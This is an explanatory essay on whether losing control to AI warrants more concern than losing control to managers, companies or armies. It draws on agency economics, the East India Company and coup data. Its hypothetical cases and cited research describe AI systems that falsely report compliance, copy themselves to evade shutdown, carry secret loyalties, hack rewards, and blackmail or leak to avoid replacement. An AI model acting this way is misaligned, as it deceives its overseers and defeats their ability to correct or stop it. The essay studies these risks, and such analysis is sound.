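# Does losing control to AI deserve more concern than losing control to firms, armies and other human groups?

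## What it means to lose control of an institution

Large organizations depend on delegation. Shareholders leave a company to its directors, directors leave the daily business to managers, and governments leave their defence to soldiers. Anyone who delegates risks that the people doing the work will start to serve their own interests. Armies have overthrown governments since ancient times. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would seldom watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

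A newer worry is that people might lose control of machines that can act on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed survey of the research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces this worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and attributes its revival to recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The old and new worries now overlap because companies and public bodies are giving AI systems work that managers, clerks and officers used to do. People disagree about whether an AI system that gained command of a company, an army or a state would be another case of the old problem or something worse. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because economists, engineers and philosophers mean different things by "control".

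### Principals and agents

Economists call the party that wants a task done the principal and the party that does it the agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, describe their relationship as a contract that gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principal wouldn't want. The principal can pay for supervision and incentives (monitoring costs), and the agent can pay to guarantee good behaviour (bonding costs). Even then, the agent's decisions will usually fall somewhat short of what would be best for the principal (the residual loss). Jensen and Meckling call the sum of these three "agency costs", and they find the problem at every level of management in firms, as well as in universities, unions and government bureaus.

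In an imaginary shipping company, the shareholders elect a board, the board appoints a chief executive, and he hires the managers who give the ships' captains their orders. The board is therefore the shareholders' agent and the managers' principal. It pays an auditor, which is monitoring. The chief executive keeps his savings in company shares that he may not sell for five years, which is bonding. The managers still fly first class more often than the business needs, which is part of the residual loss. These are ordinary costs of delegation, and the board still has control because it could replace the managers if the costs rose too high.

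An AI system can take the agent's role without signing a contract. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses "entity" for anything that can set goals: a person, a firm, a research community, or an AI system whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. The paper leaves aside whether the system is conscious. For a board with ships to run, it makes little difference whether the software wants things in the way a manager does.

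### Control, loss of control and capture

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They name four requirements, all easy to see in the shipping company. The board must be able to choose and revise its goals. It needs a working loop of observation, decision and action, so that news from the ships reaches it and its orders reach the ships. It needs enough capacity to cope with obstacles such as storms or strikes. And the goals of the people and systems under it must be close enough to its own. On this account, control always belongs to someone and exists at a particular level, so a captain may have full control of his ship on a route that the board never wanted it to take.

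Definitions of loss of control written for AI differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", so the newer definition more plainly includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no condition about recovery.

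In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed many definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They propose grading cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), from cases that are easy to contain up to human extinction. Some such grading seems necessary. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term poorly defined, and taken literally it covers even a chatbot that gets round one of its restrictions.

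The people entitled to direct an institution or system have lost control of it when they can no longer correct, redirect or stop it. Capture is a narrower term for cases in which an agent or an outsider gains effective direction of the institution against the will of those people. Every capture involves a loss of control, but people can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. A takeover is capture on the scale of a state or the world.

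*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise have done. Power to bring things about is the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions. Illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, always has a loser, because someone must be dominated. Power to bring things about can grow for everyone involved, as when a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and the patients become healthy. Similarly, route-planning software that halves a shipping company's fuel bill gives the company more of this power without taking any from its board. Showing that people have lost something when an AI system becomes more capable therefore requires a further argument.

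Power over people can be harmless. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. A chief executive who commands a company's two thousand sailors on the board's authority is in much the same position. He has captured the company only if he commands them against the board's will.

On the view Bales takes from Philip Pettit, domination requires only the ability to control others, whether or not anyone uses it. People can likewise lose control of an institution before it defies them. A board may have been unable to remove its managers for years without knowing it, because it never gave an order they objected to.

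### Four ways to lose a shipping company

Suppose pirates begin attacking ships in a strait on the company's busiest route. The board votes to send every ship the long way round, and the shareholders agree. Three months later the ships are still sailing through the strait, and the board cannot make them stop.

In version (a), the managers ignore the board. Their bonuses depend on the tonnage they deliver, and the longer route would reduce it, so they falsely report that the diversion is under way. When the board finds out and dismisses the chief executive, he keeps running the company because the captains, the bank and the port agents still deal with him.

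In version (b), an AI system runs operations. It books cargo, pays port fees and sends the captains their sailing orders. The company trained it to maximise tonnage delivered on time, as a stand-in for running a good shipping line, and it pursues tonnage. It is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its principals did not intend. It reports that the diversion is under way. When the board orders the technicians to shut it down, they find that it has copied itself to servers they cannot reach. The captains, the bank and the port agents continue to deal with it.

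The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions under which an AI system could escape control: it has the capabilities to undermine oversight, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. The same conditions explain the chief executive's success. He is able to undermine the board's oversight, his bonus gives him a motive to do so, and the board gave him authority over the bank account. In both kinds of capture, an agent with its own aim knows more than its principal, has operational control and can no longer be dismissed. The two may still differ in how hard they are to reverse. A court can send the police for a chief executive, but it is less clear how it could enforce an order against software.

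In version (c), the same AI system runs operations, but the finance director has arranged for it to secretly obey him. He owns a stake in a firm that sells armed escorts to ships in the strait. The system carries out the board's instructions faithfully until one of them affects his interests, and then it makes excuses to delay. Researchers call this a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve someone other than the person or group it appears to serve. *AI-enabled power grabs*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on global problems, describes the same arrangement on a larger scale, in which AI developers sell businesses, armies and governments systems that remain loyal to the developers.

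From the boardroom, version (c) looks like version (b), and the ships end up in the same place, but the captor is a man rather than the software. Software that reliably did what its operators intended would have prevented the capture in version (b). It would not prevent this one, because the software already does what its operator intends, and he is the wrong operator. He also doesn't need to keep dozens of managers on his side, as the chief executive did in version (a). On the scale of a state, this becomes an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group uses AI in place of the people they would once have needed.

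In version (d), nobody disobeys. The managers' bonuses, the terms of the bank loan and the directors' own chances of re-election all depend on quarterly profit, and the route through the strait is nine days shorter. When the board asks a manager to divert a ship, he replies, truthfully, that his division would miss its target. The board could change the targets, but the bank may call in the loan if profit falls, and the investment funds that vote most of the shares also go by quarterly profit, whatever the savers whose money they invest would prefer. The ships keep using the strait, although everyone involved would rather leave it.

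Here the board has lost its power to bring things about, and nobody has gained illegitimate power over it. Jensen and Meckling warn against treating a firm as a person with motives; its behaviour, they argue, is more like that of a market, the outcome of many people's conflicting aims. If they are right, "who captured the company?" may simply have no answer in a case like this. (It would be a different case if the shareholders really did want profit above the crews' safety. Then the measure would be serving its principals, and the complaint would be a moral one.)

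Version (d) can happen without AI, though AI could make it worse. Robin Hanson's essay *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects machine learning to make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than the things people care about but cannot measure. In his scenario, corporations keep delivering value "as measured by profit", but they come to do so by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, until people can no longer steer their society. Such a slow loss of human influence is usually called gradual disempowerment. It happens as institutions come to need people less, without any single seizure of power.

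The board loses the same thing in every version, but of the three that involve AI or could, the standard definition of AI loss of control clearly covers only the system that pursues its own objective. The finance director's system is under his control, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does recognise that people might direct an AI system to undermine human control. A footnote sets aside "passive" loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so widely that their own control withers, which would include an automated version (d).

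### What "deserves more concern" can mean

Whether losing control to AI deserves more concern than losing control to people depends on at least three questions: which loss is more likely, which would be worse given both the damage and how long it lasts, and where more effort would do the most good. The third is a question of marginal priority, and the answer is not always the larger danger.

The answers can differ, as an example with invented figures for the shipping company shows. Suppose that over ten years the managers have a 20 per cent chance of ignoring the board, which would cost $50 million, and the AI system has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, which would cost $1 billion. The managers are more likely to ignore the board, but the AI system would cause a larger loss if it did. Multiplying chance by cost gives an expected loss of $10 million from the managers and $20 million from the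 AI system.

Suppose the board has another $1 million to spend on prevention. Spending it on watching the managers, whom auditors already watch closely, might cut that risk from 20 per cent to 19, which would reduce the expected loss by $500,000. If engineers know how to test the AI system, spending the money on testing might cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1.5, which would reduce the expected loss by $5 million. If nobody knows how to test it and the risk falls only to 1.99 per cent, the reduction is $100,000, and the board should spend the money on watching the managers even though the AI system remains the larger danger.

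Nobody has figures this good for the real comparison. Experts surveyed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* disagree even about the first input. Some consider loss of control to AI implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Four positions on the comparison are worth testing.

- Losing control to AI deserves more concern, because a capable misaligned system would be harder to correct or remove than any group of people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* comes close to this: it names AI takeover as the organisation's top-rated problem, while counting the concentration of power in a few human hands among the most pressing in the world.
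- Losing control to human groups deserves more concern, because people already have the ambition to seize power and AI would supply the means. The title of one forum post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts it bluntly. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, supports it on severity only, in what he presents as a rough note, and he regards AI takeover as a serious risk as well.
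- The two are comparable, because the argument that competent agents with the wrong goals will end up in charge applies to corporations as much as to AI. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists this as an objection to the case for AI risk, since corporations have not destroyed humanity; a reader could equally take it as a reason to worry more about corporations.
- AI is an ordinary agency problem, which will cost principals something, as managers do, and which familiar remedies can keep within bounds. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) supports half of this, the claim that economists' tools suit AI agents with hidden aims, and that half is compatible with very large losses. Hanson holds the stronger view. He expects agency rents, the extra that agents earn because principals cannot see everything they do, to grow roughly in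 step with the value of the work, and he puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks that AI agents will break the pattern.

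## Firms: do more capable agents cost their principals more?

The view that AI is an ordinary agency problem draws most of its support from the study of companies. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how shares in large American firms had become spread among so many people that few owned enough to make watching the managers worthwhile. So the managers could run the business much as they liked. Economists call this the separation of ownership and control.

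Jensen and Meckling worked out what it costs to separate ownership from control, and who pays. Suppose a man owns all of a shipping company and runs it. If he spends $1,000 on a better office, he loses $1,000. If he then sells 70 per cent of the shares and stays on as manager, the same office costs him only $300, so he will probably spend more on it. But prospective buyers can foresee this and will offer less for the shares. He therefore pays for his expected extravagance when he sells, which gives him a reason to accept an auditor.

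One reason to expect agency costs in firms to stay moderate is that the people who cause them often end up paying for them, as long as the buyers can guess roughly how badly the agent will behave.

### Where an agency rent comes from

A small example shows how an agent can earn more than the least it would accept. The figures are illustrative and in thousands of dollars.

The shipping company wants to win a freight contract worth 100, and sends a manager to negotiate. If he prepares properly, he wins the contract with probability 0.8, but the effort is as bad for him as losing 10. If he doesn't, he wins with probability 0.4. The board sees whether he won, but not whether he prepared. He has no better offer elsewhere, and the board cannot make him pay the company if he fails.

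If the board could watch him prepare, it would pay him 10 for doing so, and he would be just willing to take the job. Since it can't, it has to offer a bonus, b, for winning. On average, preparing leaves him with 0.8b − 10 and not preparing leaves him with 0.4b. He prepares only if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, which means that b ≥ 25.

With a bonus of 25, his expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20. Subtracting 10 for his effort leaves him a rent of 10. The board keeps 80 − 20 = 60 on average. If it paid nothing and let him improvise, it would keep 40, so the rent is worth paying.

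Rivals offering to do the job for a smaller bonus would not help the board, because nobody prepares for less than 25. If the manager could pay 10 for the job in advance, the rent would disappear because the board would get it back. Poor monitoring therefore creates a rent in this example only if the agent is also unable or unwilling to put up his own money.

### What delegation costs real companies

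Companies do not report the rents their managers extract. Fraud is only slightly easier to count, because "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught", as the economist Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023).

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud usually stays hidden. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under much closer scrutiny than other companies, which made frauds already under way more likely to come to light. The paper compares how much fraud surfaced among these clients with how much surfaced elsewhere. It concludes that in normal times only a third of corporate frauds come to light, and that on average 10 per cent of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. The paper describes its figure for undetected fraud as a lower bound, and even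 the closer scrutiny presumably missed some.

*Fraud Power Laws*, an accounting paper, cites the same researchers for a loss of between $0.83 trillion and $1.14 trillion in the value of companies' shares in 2021. Listed American companies were worth roughly $50 trillion at the time, so shareholders lost something like 2 per cent of their wealth. That is a lot of money, but people still buy shares. (What shareholders lose may also be far more than dishonest managers gain, so the figure is not a measure of rents.)

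These numbers fit the idea that firms can tolerate the cost of agency problems. They also show how much can go unnoticed even in companies with boards, auditors and regulators. Averages are a poor guide to the worst cases. *Fraud Power Laws* deals with heavy tails, where very large frauds occur far more often than a bell curve would suggest. None of these estimates separates able managers from mediocre ones, so they can't show whether more capable agents do more damage.

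### The East India Company

Sometimes an entire company escapes the control of the people who authorised it. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. After its troops won the battle of Plassey in 1757, it became the strongest power in Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. By the 1850s its three armies had more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

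The company had agency problems at two levels. Its employees in India traded on their own account and took presents from local rulers. The directors in London could do little about it, partly because a letter took around six months to arrive. Parliament, in turn, had trouble governing the directors.

Parliament began trying to regain control of the East India Company in 1773, when the company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy. That year's Regulating Act obliged the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to replace the directors with commissioners. The company campaigned against it, the king let it be known that he would regard any lord who supported it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. An Act of 1784 set up a government board to supervise the company's political business. Further Acts ended its monopoly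 of trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. It kept its armies and went on governing much of India until 1858, the year after a large part of its Bengal army mutinied. Parliament took 85 years from the first Act to regain full control.

Adam Smith expected "negligence and profusion" from companies of this kind, in a passage that Jensen and Meckling quoted at the start of their paper. That describes the company's finances in 1773 fairly well, but overspending is a much smaller problem than a private army. Even so, Parliament won in the end without having to fight the company, because it could always threaten something the company's directors and officers cared about. The directors lived in London, the officers hoped to retire to Britain with their money, and the company needed loans and a renewed charter.

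The people of Bengal had no such power over the company. When famine killed a great many of them in 1770, the company kept collecting land tax.

### Hanson's argument

The dispute about whether this history carries over to AI goes back to 2019, when Paul Christiano published the essay *What failure looks like*. Its first half describes people gradually losing control to measurable goals such as profit. In the second half, some AI systems come to seek influence, and they do well on the tests people set because that gains them more influence. Eventually many of them stop cooperating at about the same time. For example, an automated company might take the money and run, and an automated police force might start seizing resources and resist being switched off.

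Robin Hanson, an economist, replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* that he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supports such a fear. The freight example fits his expectation that rents will keep pace with the value of the work. If the contract is worth 200 and preparing for it costs 20, the bonus rises to 50, the manager's rent doubles to 20, and the board's share doubles from 60 to 120. Hanson reads Christiano as predicting instead that rents and losses will grow so fast that people end up worse off than if they had never used the agents.

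Hanson also notes that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who never miss an opportunity, yet the rents these agents earn are modest. If cleverness made agents dangerous, the models should show large rents. He imagines a rich child of twelve, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and Hanson suspects the child would do better.

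What does make agency harder, on his reading of the research, is hidden information and hidden action, noisy results, impatience, aversion to risk, agents who are hard to replace, principals who can threaten more extreme outcomes, and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. Intelligence is not on the list, which is why he leaves the burden of argument with the other side. (He adds that it would be too early to work on the problem even if AI did turn out to be different, which is a separate question.)

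His list doesn't clearly favour either side. A company unhappy with one AI system can often switch to another, which should keep rents down. But an AI system's reasoning can be very hard to inspect, and copies of one system may coordinate more easily than a group of managers.

### What the economic models leave out

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who examined what agency models can tell us about AI risk, asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents. He said it didn't. He expects AI agents to earn rents of the usual size and use them to build up influence, until they have more say over the future than people do. In his scenario, the worst losses come later and outside the job, if some of the agents use their influence to fight humans. Agency models cover how much an agent can extract from its principal, but not what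 it does with those gains. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an employee who buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, which is a terrible harm to the employer but not an agency rent.

Rents also don't measure harm to anyone except the principal. A calculation of what the East India Company's managers cost its shareholders would not include the famine in Bengal.

Hanson has a better case against the first half of Christiano's scenario. The researcher Ben Garfinkel noted that societies have pursued measurable targets ever more intensively since the Industrial Revolution, and that life has kept getting better. This is a reason to doubt that half of the scenario if Christiano meant that people would soon become poorer in absolute terms.

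The argument from perfectly rational agents is weaker than it first appears. The manager in the freight example can only prepare or not prepare, and the worst he can do to the company is stay at home. A model that gives the agent no way to cause terrible harm will not predict any, even if the agent is infinitely intelligent.

Economists haven't found that agents cause more trouble when they are cleverer than their principals, but they have hardly studied the question. In the discussion that followed his essay, Hanson said that some models combine a principal of limited rationality with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't show huge extra rents. A reader who had found no such models in the five reviews the essay cited asked which ones he meant. Hanson offered three more papers, but according to the reader, each had either a perfectly rational principal or a principal and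 an agent with the same limitations. Carlier and Davidson also searched, consulted specialists in contract theory, and found two papers in which the principal could be less rational than the agent.

Carlier and Davidson stress that the results are also brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can reverse them. In the freight example, greater ability can either lower or raise the manager's rent. Suppose a more capable manager can prepare with half the effort. The bonus falls to 12.5 and his rent halves from 10 to 5. Now suppose instead that he negotiates so well that he wins 60 per cent of the time without preparing and 90 per cent of the time if he prepares. Preparation now makes less difference, so the board has to offer a bonus of 33.3 to make it worth the effort. His expected pay is 30 and his rent doubles from 10 to 20. The board keeps 60, as it did with the less capable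 manager, so he takes all of the gain.

Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. People who worry about AI accidents worry about the actions that nobody thought of. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a chemical reaction that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A few economists have modelled principals who overlook one of the agent's options. Carlier and Davidson found such models unhelpful because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. A defender of Hanson could answer that employers overlook things all the time, so ordinary agency costs already include the consequences.

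Machine-learning researchers have studied the effect of capability more directly. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) cites work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt on AI agents whose designers had specified the reward imperfectly. More capable agents often exploited the mistake, scoring higher than less capable ones on the specified measure but doing worse at what the designers really wanted. A comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* describes a 2023 experiment with less clear results. Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task, and agents based on either model sometimes overrode the aims of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to what that person could see, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its training. Both models are long out of date, and one shopping task is weak evidence, but the two results together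 suggest that how much a principal loses by using a more capable agent depends on how well the principal has specified the job.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to the example of the child monarch. Edward V of England was twelve when he came to the throne in 1483. His uncle, who was supposed to protect him, deposed him within months, became Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator removed him after 36 days on the throne. Armstrong added that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. A reader replied that what matters is whether children lose their thrones more often than adults do, but nobody in the exchange gave figures.

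Armstrong argues more generally that economists mostly study delegation where courts work and an agent who goes too far can expect punishment. In politics, where punishment is less certain, agents have often betrayed their principals completely. Armstrong concludes that Hanson's argument holds only if institutions or rivals can restrain powerful AI agents too. Carlier and Davidson give this objection less weight because they think people would stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to an agreement, and that other AI systems could help with enforcement. But the first safeguard would fail if an agent kept to the agreement until it was strong enough to break it.

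### When betrayal pays

The effect of Armstrong's point becomes clearer if the manager in the freight example has a third option. Suppose he could try to empty the company's accounts and disappear. He succeeds with probability q and gains a prize, G. If he fails, he suffers a penalty, F. If he stays honest, he earns his rent, R. A manager who cares only about his average gain will make the attempt when

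qG − (1 − q)F > R.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the prize is 1,000, the penalty is 500 and the rent is still 10. The condition becomes 1,500q > 510, so he defects if his chance of success is above 0.34.

If his chance of success is 0.30, he would lose 50 on average by trying, so he goes on negotiating freight contracts. If he then learns enough about the bank's security to raise his chance to 0.40, he would gain 100 on average, so he tries, though his aims haven't changed. The board may have watched him behave perfectly for years, but he would have behaved the same way whether he was loyal or merely below the threshold.

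The threshold responds very differently to changes in the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Chance of success above which the manager defects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Rent doubles to 20 | 0.35 |
| Penalty triples to 1,500 | 0.60 |
| Penalty falls to zero | 0.01 |
| Prize falls to 100 | 0.85 |

Paying the manager more helps very little here, because the prize is much larger than the rent. It helps more if he expects to keep the job. Twenty years of rent at 10 a year, ignoring interest, would raise the threshold to 0.47. Limiting what he can take, for instance by requiring a second signature on large payments, helps more than either.

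Hanson could accept all of this and still doubt that AI will push q above the threshold. The chance of success depends on how capable the agent is compared with everyone who might stop it, including auditors, the police and other agents. If they all become more capable together, q need not rise. Hanson's young monarch benefits from a better pool of advisers partly because some of them can watch the rest. Armstrong's worry would come true only if the agents became more capable faster than the institutions around them, or worked together against those institutions.

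The agent must also want what it would gain by defecting. A system with no use for money or power would have a G of zero, and would never defect however capable it became. So greater capability is dangerous only in an agent whose aims already conflict with its principal's. Some evidence suggests that AI systems can have such aims. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic on tests in simulated settings. Some models from every developer tested resorted to acts such as blackmail and leaking secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Because the tests left the models few alternatives, they show that this behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it would be in real use.

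So Hanson's scaling rule may well hold for rents and still predict betrayal poorly, because a rent can grow smoothly with the value of a task, while an agent decides to defect only once a threshold is crossed. Whether AI agents will reach that threshold depends on their aims and on the strength of the institutions around them, and we can learn little about either from the economics of firms.

### Whether the usual remedies work on AI agents

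Companies keep managers below the threshold by paying them, watching them and threatening to punish them. Kolt treats getting AI agents to pursue the right goals as an agency problem, and doubts that any of these remedies will carry over easily to AI.

Pay works on people because they want money for themselves. An AI agent may not, and a designer who made it want money would create the conflict of interest that pay is supposed to manage. Similarly, fines and prison do not deter a system that values neither money nor freedom, and a system that did value its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. In the example, an agent with nothing to fear from failure defects as soon as its chance of success passes 1 per cent.

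AI agents are hard to monitor because they can act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can follow. Other AI systems could monitor them, but could fail in the same ways. Kolt also observes that many failures of AI agents have nothing to do with motives. When an AI customer service agent misstates a company's refund policy, the cause is usually incompetence, which a bonus would not fix.

The law still gives the principal someone to sue. According to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, a computer program cannot at present be a legal agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. Courts can therefore hold the people behind an AI system responsible, and Kolt argues for rules that divide liability among those who design, operate and use it. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it does not deter a system that has already escaped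 their control.

AI agents might instead remove one of the main costs that economists have studied since Berle and Means. Most people dislike work, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* that designers might be able to give AI agents rewards that prevent shirking, so companies would not need to monitor their effort. In the freight example, a negotiator who didn't mind preparing would need no bonus and would earn no rent. But if the rent falls from 10 to zero, the threshold for betrayal only moves from 0.34 to 0.33. An agent might work hard without a bonus and still be dangerous. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that, although AI agents optimise something, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

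*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the reward function that guides an AI system with a contract between people. Neither can cover every situation, because the designers may not think of everything, some things take too much effort to write down, and others are impossible to measure. Economists have found that when only part of a job is measurable, it can be better to reward that part less strongly, so that the agent doesn't neglect the rest. For example, a shipping company that paid its captains only for speed would give them little reason to avoid damaging the ships.

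People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A captain ordered to reach port by Friday knows without being told that he shouldn't run down a fishing boat on the way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. They are more tentative about systems that can resist changes to their rewards. Such a system might hide information from the people who could rewrite its goals, and those people might have to "buy it out", much as a company pays a contractor to accept new terms. They also suggest that if human intervention is worse for a badly aligned system than for a well aligned one, a system's willingness to ask for help might reveal which kind it is.

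*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues with more confidence that economics can help. It divides scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals, into two familiar types. An agent that is already secretly working against its principal is a case of moral hazard, or hidden action. An agent that hides what it is like until people trust and deploy it is a case of adverse selection, as when a dealer conceals a car's faults until the sale. The manager who waits at a chance of 0.30 is of the second type, so watching his daily work more closely would not expose him. The board would need to test what he does when he believes he could get away with it.

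The paper recommends incentives that make honesty worthwhile and rules that limit what the agent can do. Kolt objects to the first remedy that nobody knows what to offer an AI agent. Limits avoid that problem because they reduce what the agent could gain by being dishonest, whatever it wants, but they also make the agent less useful. Software that needs a manager's signature for every port fee is safer than software that can pay on its own, but it saves the manager much less work.

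## Armies: how soldiers take power and why most do not

A government whose army defies it usually has nobody stronger to turn to, whereas shareholders whose managers defy them can go to court. Armstrong's point that agents betray their principals more often where punishment is uncertain therefore applies especially to armies. Soldiers can also gain more than managers can, since whoever commands the troops in a capital can hope to rule the country.

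### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a government is strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Peter Feaver (1996) pointed out that a society creates an army because it fears its enemies, and then has to fear the army as well. A government that foresees this danger may choose to build a weak army and accept more risk from foreign enemies or rebels (Besley and Robinson, 2010, *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*).

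*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that governments with dangerous enemies do not have the most to fear from their generals, even though they need the strongest armies. A general who overthrows the government must then face its enemies himself. Suppose, with invented figures, that his coup has a 70 per cent chance of success. If the enemy is weak, and the army has a 90 per cent chance of holding it off after the coup, his chance of ending up safely in power is 63 per cent. If the enemy is strong, and the army has only a 40 per cent chance of holding it off, his chance of ending up safely in power falls to 28 per cent, and he may do better to stay loyal. The paper cites two studies which found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in a crisis.

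*Appendix C*, a supplement to the paper, adds that a ruler whose army is loyal only because of an enemy has a reason to keep the enemy. He might provoke his neighbours, or stop short of defeating them completely. He will also find it hard to judge how large an army he needs, because his generals know more about the threat than he does and have a reason to mislead him if the truth would lead him to restrict them. Knowing this, he may not believe even their accurate reports.

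### How governments keep armies loyal, and what it costs

One way to discourage coups is to give soldiers a comfortable life. President Hosni Mubarak let the Egyptian armed forces run businesses for profit, including Jeep Wrangler production. Officers who run factories could lose them if the regime changes, but they also have less time to prepare for war. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, giving an army more resources than the threat calls for can cause a coup, because the army then has less to fear from acting alone.

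The army's businesses did not save Mubarak either. When crowds demanded his resignation in 2011, the army let him fall and kept its factories. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators should worry more about this kind of disloyalty than about coups. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to fight for the old ruler. Similarly, in Madagascar in October 2025, the elite unit that had helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009 sided with protesters against him, and he fled, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab*.

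Many rulers keep rival forces, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, outside the army's command. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* introduces work by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who finds that coups against these rulers succeed less often. The drawback is that some of the best troops and weapons stay near the palace, and forces set up to watch each other rarely practise fighting together. A guard can also overthrow the ruler it protects. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded Niger's presidential guard when he overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023. On 29 August 2026 other soldiers rose against Tchiani. allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026) reports that the guard saved him with the help of Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary group.

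Rulers also move officers from post to post so that none builds up a personal following. Troops may then go to war under commanders they hardly know. Promoting officers for loyalty instead of ability more obviously weakens an army. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* quotes research linking personalist rulers, who concentrate power in their own hands, with ineffective armed forces. Regimes founded by rebels seem to avoid part of this problem. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that rebel leaders have to trust their commanders in order to win, and that leaders and commanders find it easier to share power afterwards because they have already done so.

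Professional norms weaken an army the least. A government can give the best weapons and long commands to officers who think politics is none of their business, and most democracies with powerful armies depend on such norms. But a government can't create them in an emergency. It also has to give officers considerable freedom to run their own profession, so civilians may know little about what the army is doing. And a norm of obeying the government doesn't help much if the head of government is breaking the law.

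### The record since 1950

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the standard figures on coups. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition leaves out popular uprisings, foreign invasions and presidents who seize extra powers for themselves. It also leaves out plots that were never attempted, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify arrests.

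Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. More than two thirds took place in Africa and the Americas. Worldwide, there were seven or eight attempts a year. Given how many countries existed at the time, that is very roughly one attempt per country every twenty years, so most armies do not try to take power in most years.

Coups have also become rarer. On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, a 2016 radio feature, used the same researchers' work to estimate that there were about 12 attempts a year in the 1960s and at most three a year by 2016. The success rate has not fallen in the same way. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. Coups have become more common again in Africa since 2020, with ten successful ones by October 2025. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP 2026) examined successful or attempted coups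 that took place in 2025 in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin. In their latest update, dated 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added the attempt in Niger and warned that they would substantially revise the data within weeks.

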